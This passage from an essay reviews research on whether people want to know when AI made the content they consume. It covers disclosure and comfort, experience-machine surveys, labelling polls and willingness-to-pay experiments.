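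Sunstein learned about hedonic utility while working on disclosure rules in the Obama White House. When he told a friend about a new requirement to display calories in places such as cinemas, she replied, "CASS RUINED POPCORN." In his other example, doctors told his mother in 1976 that her husband had a fatal brain tumour and perhaps eighteen months to live. She told her husband that he had ordinary headaches. Sharot and Sunstein think she weighed the misery the news would cause against its usefulness, which she judged to be almost nil because there was no treatment. But he also had non-medical decisions to make, such as whom to see and what to say to them, and she may have given those too little weight.

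Kelly and Sharot (2021), in *Individual differences in information-seeking*, tested the theory in five studies with 543 people. In the first, participants imagined that friends and family had rated them on 40 traits, such as intelligence and unreliability, and said how much they would like to see each rating. They wanted to know more when the rating would be useful, when they expected to feel better knowing than not knowing, and when they often thought about the trait. Scoring one point higher on any of these three measures was associated with wanting to know about a tenth of a point more. A model with all three motives fitted the answers better than thirteen alternatives.

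Usefulness was the dominant motive for 20% of participants, feelings for 27.5%, and how often they thought about the trait for 26%. The rest had no dominant motive. Participants were stating preferences about imaginary ratings, and they were not asked about AI. Frequently thinking about a trait is also not the same as valuing knowledge of it for its own sake. It could equally produce curiosity, which *The demand for and avoidance of information* describes as a desire to fill specific gaps in what one knows.

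*Homo Ignorans* (Hertwig and Engel, 2016) uses the term "deliberate ignorance" for a conscious choice not to seek or use information. It focuses especially on cases where the information would be easy to get and potentially useful. Fear of bad news is only one motive. People avoid spoilers to preserve suspense, and orchestras audition musicians behind a screen so that the jury judges only the playing. A poetry judge might likewise refuse to hear which entrants used AI so that she judges only the poems, which may make the contest fairer. Other people prefer not to know because knowledge would make them responsible. A manager might avoid asking whether his staff used AI because he would then have to check their work, but not checking leaves his clients with the risk of any mistakes.

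Sunstein's father was kept ignorant by his wife's choice rather than his own, but she knew him well and had his interests at heart. A publisher that leaves out an AI label knows much less about its readers and may profit from the omission. People want information for different reasons, so a setting that lets each reader show or hide AI labels would respect those who choose not to know without keeping everyone else ignorant.

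### When the comfort is what counts

The second position judges something by how much good it does the person who receives it. In *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) apply this test to emotional support. They ask whether AI's expressions of empathy help people, and set aside whether AI can really feel empathy. They point out that people tire of giving empathy and favour their own group. When they tried ChatGPT, its expressions of sympathy didn't weaken over time, and it treated different groups alike. People also tell virtual agents things they would hide from other people, because they worry less about being judged.

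Inzlicht and colleagues drew much of this evidence from their own informal testing or from third parties who rated the replies, and they say researchers still need to ask the recipients. But if AI can comfort people who have nobody else to turn to, it would be perverse to dismiss that comfort because it comes from AI.

Taken further, the argument implies that disclosure is sometimes a harm. A letter of condolence might give the widow 8 units of comfort while she believes her friend wrote it, and only 3 once she learns that AI did. If she has no decision to make, telling her takes away 5 units of comfort and gains her nothing. Inzlicht and colleagues reject this conclusion. They call it "dishonest and manipulative" to deploy empathic AI without transparency, and say that users deserve to know. They also think disclosure need not destroy the benefit, because people can be moved by a television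 character they know to be fictional. The loss may be small in some settings, since Festor and colleagues found that ratings of relationship advice depended more on the text than on the label.

Critics reply that where disclosure does destroy the comfort, the comfort depended on deception. *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* compares AI empathy with placebos, which can make patients feel better without an active ingredient. A doctor who hides that a pill is a placebo may relieve a patient's pain, but he does so by misleading her. A hedonist can still accept the deception if it does more good than harm, but he must count the effects of discovery, including the widow's doubts about every other letter she has kept.

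There is also an instrumental case against the deception. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) proposes that human empathy matters partly because it changes what we expect of the other person, such as closeness and future commitment. If the widow thinks her friend spent an evening on the letter, she may expect him to visit, and may turn to him in the next bad week. A letter that took him ten seconds is much weaker evidence that he will support her. The 5 units of comfort she loses on learning the truth may come partly from correcting a mistaken expectation of him.

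Other harms would fall on people who never receive the AI's comfort. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* argues that people with a tireless source of sympathy will stop seeking empathy from one another and stop giving it. Inzlicht and colleagues mention a similar risk, that people will come to find ordinary, conditional human sympathy disappointing. These are predictions about long-term effects. Disclosure alone wouldn't prevent those effects, because someone can rely too heavily on a companion she knows is AI.

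### A model of what labels cost

A label can also make people value something less even when it is good. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) includes this possibility in a mathematical model of a content platform such as YouTube. In the model, a human-made video has quality 1, and an AI-made video is cheaper to make and has quality v, which can be higher or lower than 1. Viewers value an AI-made video at v if it is unlabelled and at f × v if it is labelled. The fraction f varies evenly across creators, from 0, where the audience places no value on a labelled AI video, to 1, where the label makes no difference.

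Without a disclosure rule, the platform labels the AI videos its software detects. Under the rule, creators must label their own AI videos. Those who hide their use of AI and get caught face a penalty, and viewers value their work even less.

Consider AI videos that have a quality of 1.2 and cost half as much to make as human ones, with the other settings taken from the researchers' own illustrations. The detector is right 60% of the time, the platform keeps 30% of revenue, a human video costs 0.5, and exposure cuts the value of a labelled video by another fifth. A creator with an f of 0.5 compares her expected earnings:

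| | No disclosure rule | Disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|
| Make the video without AI | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Use AI and label it | – | 0.17 |
| Use AI without labelling it | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The last figure assumes the penalty that is most profitable for the platform. The rule leads her to switch from AI back to human work, so viewers get a video of quality 1 instead of 1.2. Across all creators, average quality falls from about 1.15 to 1.09, but the share of videos that are unlabeled AI work falls from 31% to zero. The platform gains because the average value viewers place on its videos, after their discounts, rises from 0.94 to 0.96.

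More generally, Wu and colleagues find that the rule always reduces creators' total profit and raises average quality only when AI content is worse than human content. A platform would choose the rule only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate.

These results depend on assumptions that make disclosure look worse. Wu and colleagues assumed the spread of f rather than measuring it. Viewers in their model also assume that every unlabelled video is human-made. If they were suspicious, they would value unlabelled videos less too, and human creators would gain from a reliable way to tell human videos from AI ones. The model also gives viewers no practical benefit from a label, such as avoiding an error or noticing a sales pitch, so it can't show whether disclosure leaves them better or worse off overall.

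The model also treats every discount alike. Someone who ignores a sound first-aid video because it is labelled as AI-made is making a mistake and misses something useful. Someone else may love a song about grief because she thinks the singer lived through it. If she learns that AI wrote and sang it, the song may really be worth less to her, because her earlier enjoyment depended on a false belief. Both people could have the same f in the model.

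## What experiments on the experience machine show

In surveys, most people who read Nozick's original story say they would refuse the machine. They may value reality, or they may just prefer the lives they have to ones they don't know. To find out which, philosophers have rewritten the story many times since 2010 and compared the answers.

### The refusals and the reasons behind them

Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, surveyed students in four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven machine stories. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 (84%) chose reality, and the philosophy and marketing students' answers did not differ significantly. Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a much shorter version, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 71% of their participants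 refused the machine.

Weijers also asked the students to explain their choices. Of those who refused, 34% ignored one of the story's stipulations, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. Some students felt they couldn't plug in because they had responsibilities to others, though Nozick had said that everyone else could plug in too. A mother who refuses because her children need her may not value reality for its own sake.

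Weijers attributed another 10% of the refusals to overactive imagination, because these students found the machine scary or unnatural. The Encyclopedia calls this unfair, since the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's reasons for staying out. But even if we discard all these refusals along with the misreadings, assume that no answer falls into both groups, and keep all 13 acceptances, about 37 of the remaining 50 students (74%) still refuse. Misreading therefore probably doesn't explain why most students refused, although the calculation relies on the students' own explanations, and people are often wrong about what caused a quick judgment.

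Löhr (2018) found that trained philosophers were no better than other people at following the stipulations. According to the Encyclopedia, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality gave reasons that ignored or embellished the story, compared with 39% of other people. One philosopher, for example, objected that a girlfriend would be sad. The philosophers were also only slightly more consistent across versions of the story. Some people without philosophical training refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it. Critics take this as a sign of bias, but it needn't be, because a person can care a great deal about the truth without assuming that strangers do.

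### Learning that you are already inside

The main rival explanation for the refusals is status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, cites an experiment in which students randomly received either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. Roughly half should have preferred the other gift, but only about 10% swapped when given the chance.

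One way to test for this bias is to reverse the choice, so that people imagine they are already in the machine. De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, tried this with groups of 24 students. In his story, quoted in the blog post *a response to experience machine* (2022), you are told that you are living in an experience machine and that the operators connected you by mistake. You can return to your real life, or stay and have the conversation erased from your memory. Versions of the story differed in how they described your real life.

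| Real life outside the machine | Stay | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| No description | About half | About half |
| "Not at all like" life so far | 59% | 41% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

The 13% is the best known of these figures. The Encyclopedia quotes it without mentioning the prison, which makes it look as if hardly anyone wants reality once they are used to a machine. Carlsmith objects that people can value reality without choosing it under all conditions, just as someone who likes both apples and oranges can prefer a hundred apples to a rotten orange.

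Carlsmith also sees a problem in asking people to believe that a machine designed for pleasure produced their present lives. A participant who thinks of her tax forms and her bad back may conclude that the real world must be terrible. De Brigard's story explains that past unpleasantness was preparing her for greater pleasure later, but the promise of that pleasure gives her another reason to stay in the machine.

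The Monaco version is the best evidence of status quo bias. It offered both reality and wealth, so anyone who cared about either had a reason to leave, yet half the students stayed. With only 24 answers, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%. The students may also have stayed because they were reluctant to lose everyone they knew.

Even a strong status quo bias wouldn't show that people place no value on reality. Suppose a woman values contact with reality at *r*, the machine's extra pleasure at *g*, and staying where she is at *s*. If she starts outside, she refuses to plug in when *r + s > g*. If she starts inside, she leaves only when *r > g + s*. With invented values of 6 for *r*, 7 for *g* and 3 for *s*, she stays wherever she starts, because 9 is more than 7 and 6 is less than 10. She seems to want only to keep what she has, but if neither life were familiar, she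 would give up as much as 6 units of pleasure for reality.

De Brigard (2025) still doubts that the refusals show that people value reality. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, he adds risk aversion to the possible explanations and points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. But Second Life users know that they are in a virtual world and meet real people there, so they give up much less than the user of Nozick's machine, who is alone and deceived.

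### Boris, who has lived half his life in the machine

De Brigard's stories give the machine the advantage of familiarity that Nozick's gave to reality. Weijers wanted a story in which neither had it. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, divides the changes into three steps:

1. He rewrote Nozick's story to remove distractions, but still asked readers to choose for themselves. Support for the machine rose by 16 percentage points.
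2. He asked what a stranger should do, since people may judge more coolly when the life isn't their own. Support rose by another 12 points.
3. He gave the stranger, Boris, a divided past. Boris learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without ever noticing the switches. Support rose by 12 points more.

In the final version, students had to ignore the effects on Boris's family and on society, assume that the machines always work perfectly, and pick the life that would be best for Boris himself. About 55% of the roughly 80 students chose the machine, compared with 16% of those who read Nozick's original story.

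That sample is too small to show whether a majority favours the machine, because the true figure could be anywhere from about 44% to 65%. The evidence for the third step is also weak. In an earlier run in 2011, giving Boris a divided past raised support for the machine from 48% (45 of 93 students) to 60% (75 of 124), a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance even on a lenient one-sided test. Most of the total change came from rewriting the story and choosing for someone else, and neither measures status quo bias alone.

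Boris's past also favours the machine. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened there, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones happened in reality. Readers also learn that experiences in the machine are "vastly more enjoyable and varied". About 45% of the students still chose reality for him, even though he would have much less pleasure there.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, removed that drawback. In this version, Boris will be equally happy and live equally long in either life, and the machine will not malfunction. Of 81 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, 73 chose the real life for him. Seven of the other eight gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

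Respondents could tick only "machine" or "real life", with no option for indifference, although a hedonist should think the two lives equally good. According to the Encyclopedia, this omission is serious enough to undermine the study. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference, and that indifferent people should have ticked the two boxes about equally often.

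The second part of that reply is weak, because someone who thinks the lives are equal might still tick "real life" as a hedge. The explanations are better evidence. In most of them, people said that reality matters in itself, but this can't show how much pleasure people would give up for it.

The two Boris studies together suggest that whether people choose reality depends on how much pleasure they would have to give up. About 90% chose reality when it meant giving up no pleasure, and 45% when it meant giving up a great deal. This is what we would expect if many people value both pleasure and reality. Rowland thinks many people do, and that they give pleasure more weight, a view Rowland calls "pleasure-weighted non-hedonism".

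Another possibility is that slightly more than half of people are hedonists who choose reality only when they lose no pleasure by it, while most of the others would give up almost any amount of pleasure for it. Only a study that tested intermediate losses of pleasure could distinguish these explanations. The studies also used different samples and different wording, with Rowland adding assurances that the machine was safe.

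### Losing one's friends

Basil Smith (2011) objected to De Brigard's studies on the grounds that leaving the machine might mean losing all one's friends, and that wanting to keep them isn't irrational. He also criticised the small samples and the lack of detail on procedure. Smith ran his own survey in two countries, with people from varied backgrounds. Weijers reports that 71% chose to stay in the machine when Smith emphasised that leaving meant starting life anew, compared with 59% in the most similar of De Brigard's versions.

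The story in Weijers's *Intuitive Biases* paper has the same problem. You learn at a conference that you are in an experience machine, visit reality by taking a blue pill, and find it a little more mundane than the life you know. Nearly all your friends and family are in machines of their own or don't exist. When Weijers told people this story, many more chose the machine than with Nozick's version, but they may have chosen it to return to their families.

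Weijers later tested the effect of relationships directly, with American adults recruited online. The first group of 140 read about a machine for one user, who would be spared the health problems of normal life and would meet enhanced versions of her favourite people but nobody real. When asked what would be best for themselves, 42% said they should accept a permanent place in the machine. Another 101 people read the same story, except that all their friends and relatives had already entered machines of their own and could no longer be reached. In this group, 68% said they should accept.

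The 26-point difference suggests that many people who choose reality do so because their friends are there. Weijers concluded that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, but the percentages are shares of people and don't measure how much each person values reality.

People who stay out for their friends may also care about reality. The machine offers improved copies of everyone the user loves, so a woman who turns it down for the sake of her real sister wants something it can't supply. She may care about real relationships but have little interest in accurate beliefs as such. The 32% who would stay out even with everyone gone must have other reasons, perhaps a love of truth, a wish for real achievements, or distrust of the machine.

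In the first group, people who were more interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed more often were more likely to accept. Weijers tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, and called this part of the work "fishing".

### Pills and pure pleasure

Hindriks and Douven also offered people a pill that produces pleasant experiences. The Encyclopedia reports that 29% accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill. The pill may seem less strange than the machine, but its users also give up less, because it changes how they feel without changing what they perceive. They still see their real friends and can learn what is happening in the world. The higher acceptance rate may therefore mean that people mind losing touch with reality more than they mind artificial pleasure. Still, nearly half refused the pill, so some people who refuse the machine may be objecting to unearned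 pleasure rather than to false beliefs.

A different complaint is that these devices offer too much to be a fair test of hedonism. Inglis (2021) argues in *The Universal pure pleasure machine* that people might enter Nozick's machine to pursue beauty or philosophy there. She therefore asked about a machine that supplies only pleasure, and found that most people rejected it. This is good evidence against hedonism but weaker evidence that people value reality, because someone who rejects pure pleasure might still accept an imaginary life full of adventures and friends.

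### Whether questionnaires can answer the question

Smith also argued that no questionnaire could test De Brigard's scenarios, because a student filling in a form does not feel the confusion and fear of a person who really learned that her life was a simulation. Weijers (2012), in *We Can Test the Experience Machine*, quotes Smith's claim that only "confronted agents", people in the state of mind the situation would produce, can show how they would react. Smith adds that survey respondents describe how they think they should react.

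Weijers responds that De Brigard was studying judgments about well-being, not trying to predict behaviour. Smith replies in *Affect, Rationality, and the Experience Machine* that people with the wrong emotions give almost worthless answers, though he exempts thought experiments that people can understand with little emotion.

Smith's objection matters most for predicting how many people would unplug in the first hour after learning the truth. Panic would distort a measure of what they would prefer after learning the facts and thinking it over, and a calm opinion about how one ought to choose may be closer to that preference. The questions about Boris also require less emotional imagination than De Brigard's. But respondents still give up nothing by choosing one survey answer over another.

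Economists have tried to add real consequences. An entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2023), where researchers record their plans in advance, describes an experiment about a participant called Alex, who will receive two economics books with either original handwritten notes from the authors or fake ones. Alex prefers the originals, but nobody could tell them apart by looking.

Other participants decide how much of Alex's cash bonus to give up so that he gets the originals. If someone chooses the originals over the fakes plus $7, but chooses the fakes plus $10 over the originals, she values the originals at between $7 and $10 of Alex's money. The researchers measure this value both when Alex will learn which books he has and when he won't.

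Arrieta Zefferino, in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, reports a study that also had people choose for others. Of the participants, 42% treated a person's welfare as independent of what he believed, 22% treated it as depending only on his beliefs, and 29% cared about both. So 71% gave some weight to how things really were. In the planned experiment with the books, Alex wouldn't have to leave a familiar life or trust a strange machine. But participants would know that he prefers the originals, so they might choose them out of respect for his wishes without sharing his preference. They would also be spending his money rather than their own.

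### What a decisive experiment would need

A better survey would assign people at random to stories that differ in where the person starts (in reality, in the machine, or half in each), how much more pleasant the machine is (not at all, somewhat, or vastly), and whether she has real friends outside. That makes 18 stories. With 200 respondents for each, every percentage would be accurate to within about 7 points, compared with about 20 for De Brigard's groups. The survey would need a "no difference" option, and the researchers would have to decide in advance how to treat people who misread the story.

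The stories in which the machine is only somewhat more pleasant than reality would be the most informative. If nearly everyone chooses reality when the two are equally pleasant, but most switch as soon as the machine is slightly better, they were probably choosing reality because they gave up no pleasure by doing so. If the share choosing reality falls slowly as the machine improves, whether people start in reality or in the machine, many people are willing to give up some pleasure for reality.

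Respondents would still be choosing between lives they have never led. *Yes, we can! But should we?* (2026) warns that for experiences unlike anything people have known, "there may be no settled preference to consult". Letting respondents try something similar first would help, and AI companions make that more practical.

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, used diaries and interviews to follow 16 young adults in romantic relationships with AI companions. They felt better and learned social skills, but became less interested in human partners and compared the relationship to a drug they couldn't quit. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) describes users who took pain and rejection as signs that such a relationship was real, so a convincing artificial world might have to include some unhappiness. These studies record how people live with companions they chose, but don't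 test whether they would give up an equally pleasant relationship with a person or accept being deceived.

Researchers could test this on a small scale. Volunteers would agree to exchange messages for a month with a partner who might be a person or an AI system, and to have no contact afterwards. Beforehand they would try both kinds of partner, with honest labels, and see evidence that people enjoy the two equally when they don't know which is which. The researchers would then ask the volunteers how much of their payment they would give up to raise the chance of a human partner from 50% to 90% if they would never find out which they got, and how much they would pay to be told at the end. The first amount would measure how much they value human company, and the second how much they value knowing whether they had it.

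## What people say about knowing, and what they give up to know

Most people tell pollsters that they want to know when AI is involved, but they can say so without having to give anything up. In a handful of experiments where readers and players spent real money or time, learning that AI had made a story or a game did little to change what people would pay for it. Paying for a story is different from paying to know who wrote it, though, and very few researchers have asked people to pay for that knowledge.

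### What Americans tell pollsters

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). Of these, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people had made pictures, videos and text, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could.

People can have many reasons for wanting to be able to tell whether AI made something. A grandmother might worry about a fake video of her grandson asking for money, but not care whether AI composed the music in a waiting room.

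Pew also described seven situations in which people find out afterwards that AI was involved. In one, respondents imagined a painting they really liked and said whether learning that AI had made it would change their view. Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* gives the answers:

| Where AI turned out to be involved | More negative | No change |
|---|---|---|
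| Writing a political candidate's speech | 71% | 25% |
| Deciding on a loan application | 57% | 35% |
| Writing an informative news article | 56% | 36% |
| Making a painting | 49% | 48% |
| Recommending a doctor's promising treatment | 45% | 41% |
| Answering a customer service enquiry | 41% | 53% |
| Creating a song | 38% | 58% |

Few people reacted favourably. The largest such share was 13%, for the medical treatment.

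The "no change" answers make the 76% harder to interpret. If everyone answered both questions, at least 34% of respondents said both that it is very important to be able to tell and that they would like an AI song just as much (76 + 58 − 100 = 34). These answers can be consistent, because people may care about fake videos but not about songs. Pew didn't ask whether these respondents would want to be told that a song was made by AI. Any who would must have a reason other than how much they would like the song, such as concern for musicians' pay or simply wanting to know.

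Respondents were also predicting their own reactions. Someone who says she doesn't care whether AI made a song may feel differently on learning that it made the one she danced to at her wedding.

The reactions were strongest for the speech, perhaps because voters treat a speech as evidence of what the candidate thinks. But Pew asked about liking the candidate rather than the speech, while it asked about liking the painting and the song themselves. So the difference between 71% for the speech and 38% for the song doesn't show that people mind AI in politics nearly twice as much as AI in music.

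Young people were far more likely than older people to object to AI art. Among adults under 30, 66% would like the painting less and 53% would like the song less, compared with 36% and 26% of those 65 and over. Unfamiliarity with AI probably doesn't explain this, because 62% of the younger group had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 32% of the older group.

### Support for labels

People also favour labels when pollsters ask about them directly. Verasight's *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support* reports that 71% of 1,509 US adults surveyed in the summer of 2025 favoured requiring clear labels on content that AI had generated or heavily modified. Another 6% were opposed, and 23% were neutral or unsure. A person can support such a rule without planning to read the labels.

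However, Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* reports that 57% of people in the same survey were at least somewhat confident that they could recognise such content without labels, while 34% were not confident. Only weeks earlier, Pew had found that 53% lacked confidence. Such a large gap suggests that the answers depend a good deal on how pollsters word the question and whom they recruit.

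The largest of these surveys outside the United States is about music. The French streaming company Deezer commissioned the polling firm Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries, including Brazil, Germany and Japan, in October 2025. According to Deezer (2025), 80% agreed that fully AI-generated music should carry a clear label, and 52% felt uncomfortable about not being able to tell it from human music.

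Deezer's headline finding was that 97% of respondents failed a listening test. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) describes the test as three samples of rock music, two by AI and one from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. If passing meant classifying all three correctly, people who tossed a coin for each would have passed 12.5% of the time, compared with the respondents' 3%. This suggests that something about these tracks misled the respondents, so the result is weak evidence of how well people can recognise AI music in general.

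Deezer also had an interest in the result, because it advertises itself as the only streaming platform that tags AI music. Respondents seem to have learned their test results before answering other questions, so many may have been asked about labels just after finding out that they had mistaken AI music for human work.

Of the 6,791 people who stream music, 73% would like to know if their service was recommending AI music, but only 45% would like to filter it out. At least 28% want to know without wanting a filter. They may prefer to decide song by song, or just want to know. Of all the streamers, 66% said they would listen to AI music at least once out of curiosity.

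More recent polling mostly covers people's exposure to AI content. Fortune (2026) reports a Harris Poll in which 39% of Generation Z users said they were seeing a flood of low-quality AI content, and one in three said they had to "train" their feeds to see what they wanted. Training a feed takes effort, but these users do it to get better videos rather than to learn who made them.

### Paying for stories and games

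Economists often measure what something is worth to people with a method devised by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. A participant states the most she would pay, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the price is below her figure, she buys at that price, and otherwise she doesn't buy. Since her figure doesn't set the price, she does best to state her true maximum. Suppose the ending of a story is worth 30 cents to her. If she says 20 and the price is 25, she misses a bargain, and if she says 40 and the price is 35, she overpays. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) uses this method to price AI-written text, on the grounds that surveys predict behaviour poorly when answers have no financial consequences.

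*AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) measured what people would give up to finish a short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. GPT-4 wrote the story in the style of the author Jason Brown. The researchers led half of the 654 American participants to believe that Brown had written it and told the other half that ChatGPT had. They stopped the story partway through and asked participants how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text to read it.

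People who knew that AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, a fairly small but clear difference. But they offered almost the same amount of money and time for the ending as the other group, with differences of 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes that were not statistically significant.

Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Most said this was because it is more meaningful, and many were concerned about writers' livelihoods. But even in this group, those who thought ChatGPT wrote the story offered about as much as those who thought Brown wrote it.

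This is good evidence that a stated preference for human writing does not always affect what people pay. But the participants were already halfway through the story and may have wanted to know how it ended, whoever wrote it. Someone who dislikes AI fiction might never have started. Participants also didn't have to choose between a human story and an AI one. A reader who would pay 18 cents for the ending of an AI story might still pick the human one if offered both.

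*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested the preference in three studies of computer games, with 1,025 participants. Some participants designed small games with the help of an AI coding agent, while an AI system designed other games on its own. Players then said how much they would pay, up to a dollar, to play one of these games for at least a minute instead of a plain black-and-white version.

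Players who saw no label showing who had designed each game would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games than for the human participants' games, and players who saw the label would pay 6.0 cents more. Players needed the labels to tell the games apart, since those without them thought the AI's games about as likely to be human-made as the participants' games. Those with labels recalled them correctly for 93% of games.

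However, the "human" games were also partly made by AI, so people who object to AI had little reason to prefer them. Playing a simple game for a minute may also be too trivial for authorship to matter much. The average could also hide opposite reactions, if some players paid more for a game when told that a person had designed it and others paid less. If the labels really changed few purchases, they had almost no practical value to these players. The players might still have wanted the labels, but the experiment only measured what they would pay for the games.

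### AI pictures in the news

Readers have a stronger practical reason to care about the source when they are reading news. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a real article with either a press photograph or a closely matched AI image. Half of each group also saw a line stating the picture's source. Participants could then sign up for the outlet's weekly newsletter, which was free but would take time to read. Sign-up rates hardly varied. They were 36.5% among people who saw the uncredited photograph and between 37.0% and 39.3% in the other groups.

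People's beliefs about the picture seemed to matter more. Participants who thought it was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to sign up for the newsletter, even when the picture was a real photograph. Of those who saw the uncredited photograph, 47% thought AI had made it. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive demand. That may be right, but they asked about the picture after offering the newsletter, and they couldn't assign beliefs at random. Readers who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect it of using AI.

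*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) describes a German experiment in which 17,199 readers of the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, nearly all of them subscribers, took one of two picture quizzes. Readers asked to tell AI images from real photographs got 28% of answers right, while those asked to name the countries where photographs were taken got 88% right.

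The AI quiz made readers more worried about misinformation and slightly less trusting of all news, including the *Süddeutsche*. It didn't change how much they said they would pay. But over the next three days they visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often than the other group, and after five months about 3% of them had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4% of the others. Abel and Johnson's participants, by contrast, professed a preference that didn't show in their spending.

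They were probably paying for reliable news, and a newspaper that checks its pictures saves them from judging each one. This fits the view that people want to know about AI for practical reasons. A follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no remaining difference in concern.

### Readers who look for themselves

Some people raise the question of authorship without a researcher prompting them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examines 863 reviews of Amazon bestsellers that gave three stars or fewer. An AI system flagged 38 of them (4.4%) as expressing suspicion that AI had written the book. It flagged 13 of the 37 reviews of books about generative AI, but under 6% of reviews in every other category.

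Few of the suspicious reviewers seem to have investigated. Two of the 38 did not mention AI authorship. Of the other 36, seven gave no evidence and 19 complained mainly about the prose style, shallow content or poor writing. Four pointed to visible signs of AI, such as odd pictures in a colouring book, and three doubted that the author existed, which a reader might discover by looking the author up. Two reviewers made the accusation about books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Some reviewers may use "written by AI" simply to mean that a book is bad.

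The books under suspicion also ranked no lower on the bestseller lists than the rest, but if suspicion had ruined a book's sales, it would never have appeared on those lists. Critical reviews also don't include readers who wondered about an author, looked the author up and were satisfied.

Platforms now give readers easier ways to check for AI text. Readers of the newsletter platform Substack can open a menu on a post and get an estimate of how much of it is AI text (McPhee, 2026, *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature*). According to The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’*, the company uses "Claudefishing" to mean discovering that a post you admired for its human voice came from a bot. Running a scan takes a few seconds and may spoil a post the reader enjoyed. If many readers scan posts after finishing them, that would be better evidence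 of a wish to know than any of the polls, although some will be scanning to expose a rival's use of AI.

LinkedIn has a button for reporting posts that seem like "AI slop", a common term for low-quality AI content. More than 1 million people clicked it in two weeks, according to *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* (Rogelberg, 2026). That is about 0.08% of LinkedIn's more than 1.3 billion registered users, though many of them rarely visit. A person who clicks the button already suspects AI and wants to complain about it, so the clicks measure annoyance more than curiosity.

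Other settings let users avoid AI content. Since 2025, Pinterest has let people reduce AI images in categories such as art, fashion and home decor. The setting doesn't cover videos (9to5Mac, 2025), and Quartz reports that the company promises only that users will "see less". *Deezer will let listeners completely filter out AI music* (Bonk, 2026) describes a stricter control. Egbon (2026) writes in *You can block AI slop and spam on these social media platforms* that users of some other platforms have to make a dedicated effort to keep AI content out.

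A listener who turns on a filter for AI music gives something up, as people do when they wait for a human reply or leave a ranked feed, because she may miss songs she would have enjoyed. Deezer could compare the share of its users who turn the filter on with the 45% of streamers who told Ipsos they would like one. Some of the difference would come from people who never found the setting. But a listener can use the filter to get human music without ever learning which songs it removed.

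### Putting a price on the answer

The tokens in Prajod and colleagues' news study come closer to measuring what people will give up to know, but few of the readers gave AI as their reason for spending them. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) proposes testing whether reliable disclosure changes what people will pay for art, especially for works they liked and believed to be human-made. That would again measure the value of the art, not the value of knowing who made it. The paper also reports that people tend to credit the works they like to human artists, so the people who enjoyed a picture most may have the most to lose by asking who made it.

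An experiment on whether people value the knowledge itself would need to let them pay not to know. Participants would read a story, estimate how likely it is that AI wrote it, and then say how much they would pay to learn the answer or to avoid learning it. They could offer up to a dollar either way. If they could pay only to learn the answer, researchers couldn't distinguish people who dread it from people who don't care.

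The researchers would divide participants at random into three groups, with the average prices below invented for illustration:

| What they can learn | What they can do with it | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI wrote the story | Choose whether to read another by the same author | 20 cents |
| Whether AI wrote the story | Nothing | 12 cents |
| The month in which the story was written | Nothing | 9 cents |

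The practical use of knowing the author would then be worth 8 cents (20 − 12). People would pay 9 cents to satisfy their curiosity about a fact that hardly matters, which leaves 3 cents (12 − 9) for whatever is special about knowing whether AI wrote the story. They might pay even those 3 cents just to get rid of a nagging question. In case people object to paying money for the answer, some participants could instead spend minutes copying text, as participants did in Abel and Johnson's study.

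Measuring an amount this small would take a large sample. The prices in Conlon and Schwardmann's first study had a standard deviation of about 32 cents. If prices for knowledge varied as much, researchers would need about 1,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-cent difference, but only about 20 in each group to detect a 30-cent difference.

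## How people react when they learn that software selects what they see

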